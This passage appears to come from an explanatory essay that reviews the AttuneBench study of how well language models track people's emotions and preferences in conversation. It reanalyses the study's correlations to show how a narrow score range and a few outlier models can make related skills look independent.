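Lubrano and colleagues wanted to know whether models could follow a real person's feelings through a conversation. They recruited 11 adults in the United States, who had 200 conversations with eight chatbots on topics such as debt, friendship and illness.

For each turn of the conversation, the participants did the following:

1. They marked changes in their mood, using 20 emotion words.
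2. They answered yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's reply, such as whether it had given advice, and said whether they had wanted it to.
3. They compared the original reply with a second one based on their feedback and a third they had written themselves.

The researchers then gave the conversations to 11 other models one turn at a time. Each model wrote its own reply, then predicted the participant's answers. Apart from the judge's rating of the replies, the scores are based on the participants' own annotations:

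| What the model did | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the participant's emotions | F1, exact matches only | .106 | .141 |
| Name the participant's emotions | F1, partial credit for similar emotions | .227 | .278 |
| Say what the chatbot's reply did | Accuracy | .832 | .862 |
| Say what the participant wanted it to do | Accuracy | .767 | .827 |
| Predict which of two replies the participant preferred | Accuracy (guessing gives .5) | .450 | .646 |
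| Write a reply | Rating by Mistral Large, from 0 to 1 | .691 | .844 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 were the best at predicting which reply participants preferred, but the worst at identifying what participants wanted a reply to do. Mistral Large was the best at identifying what they wanted, but only average at predicting their preferences. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that a model's rank on one task is largely independent of its rank on another, and that emotional intelligence consists of separate skills.

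Combining most of these measures into one score hides such differences. The combined scores ranged only from 50.1 for Grok 4 to 54.3 for Opus 4.6 on a 100-point scale.

The researchers also had three annotators predict the participants' answers for seven conversations. The annotators identified the preferred reply correctly 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, so the best did better than any model's overall average and the worst did no better than guessing. All three named the participants' emotions more accurately than any model had across the full set (.168 to .192), though on far fewer conversations.

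One annotator had been the participant in one of the seven conversations and, weeks later, correctly predicted their own earlier preferences only 60% of the time. This is a single case, but it shows how inconsistent people's reports about their own experiences can be.

### How weak correlations can arise

Rankings can look independent even when the underlying skills are closely related. Lubrano and colleagues calculated most of their correlations across 2,200 results, one for each model in each conversation. The last column below instead uses the 11 models' average scores. Apart from the last figure, which they also report, it is calculated here from their published averages:

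| Pair of measures | Across 2,200 results | Across 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Naming emotions: exact matches and partial credit | .61 | −.38 |
| Naming emotions (exact) and predicting the preferred reply | .03 | .66 |
| Naming emotions (partial credit) and predicting the preferred reply | −.04 | −.32 |
| Naming emotions (exact) and writing replies | .09 | .65 |
| Naming emotions (partial credit) and writing replies | .12 | −.28 |
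| Predicting the preferred reply and saying what participants wanted | −.10 | −.36 |

The same emotion labels can be scored by exact match or with partial credit, but models that score higher on one method tend to score somewhat lower on the other. The quality of models' written replies also tends to rise with their exact-match scores but fall with their partial-credit scores. At least one of the two methods must therefore be a poor measure of how well models recognise emotions.

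This is likely because the scores fall in a narrow range. With exact matching, ten of the 11 models scored between .133 and .141, so a tiny change in any score can reorder them. Differences between models account for only 0.3% of the variation in this measure across conversations. Nearly all the rest comes from differences between conversations and from noise.

The correlations across 2,200 results provide almost no evidence about whether models' skills at the two tasks go together. Differences between models account for about 20% of the variation in predicting preferred replies. Even if the two skills were perfectly correlated across models, those differences could contribute only about √(.003 × .20) = .02 to the correlation across conversations, which was reported as .03.

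The attenuation formula from the discussion of human raters shows the same effect in general. Suppose two tests measure skills with a true correlation of .8, and each model's score has a standard error of 2 points:

| True spread between models (standard deviation) | Reliability of each test | Correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10² / (10² + 2²) = .96 | .77 |
| 2 points | 2² / (2² + 2²) = .50 | .40 |

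Both rows cover the same tests and skills, and only the models differ. With 11 models and an expected correlation of .40, the correlation in a single study could easily fall anywhere from about −.25 to .8.

One or two models can also change the result. In the last row of the AttuneBench table, the correlation between predicting preferred replies and saying what participants wanted is −.36 across all eleven models, but .17 without the two Claude Opus models. These two come from the same company and probably share much of their training, so they may be closer to one unusual case than two.

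Some of the AttuneBench results are stronger. Scores for predicting preferred replies varied much more, and the researchers could reliably distinguish 47 of the 55 pairs of models. One of the Opus models led on this task for seven of the 11 participants, but Opus 4.7 did worse than Mistral Large at saying what participants wanted for nine of the 11. So Opus does seem strong at predicting preferred replies and weak at saying what people want, but we can't infer much from this about how the two skills are related in models generally.

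Neither FACET nor AttuneBench examines whether scores on established tests such as the STEU predict how models treat people. In AttuneBench, the 11 models never talked to the participants, and another model judged the models' replies. A direct test would give the same models the STEU and have them talk to new participants, who would rate how well each model understood them.

The choice of models would matter as much as the number. If all of them are recent and similarly capable, their scores will be too similar to reveal real correlations. Adding small, old models would widen the range, but the larger models would probably do better at everything, so any correlation might reflect only model size. Researchers could avoid both problems by training many versions of one model, all the same size, to differ in how well they reason about emotions.
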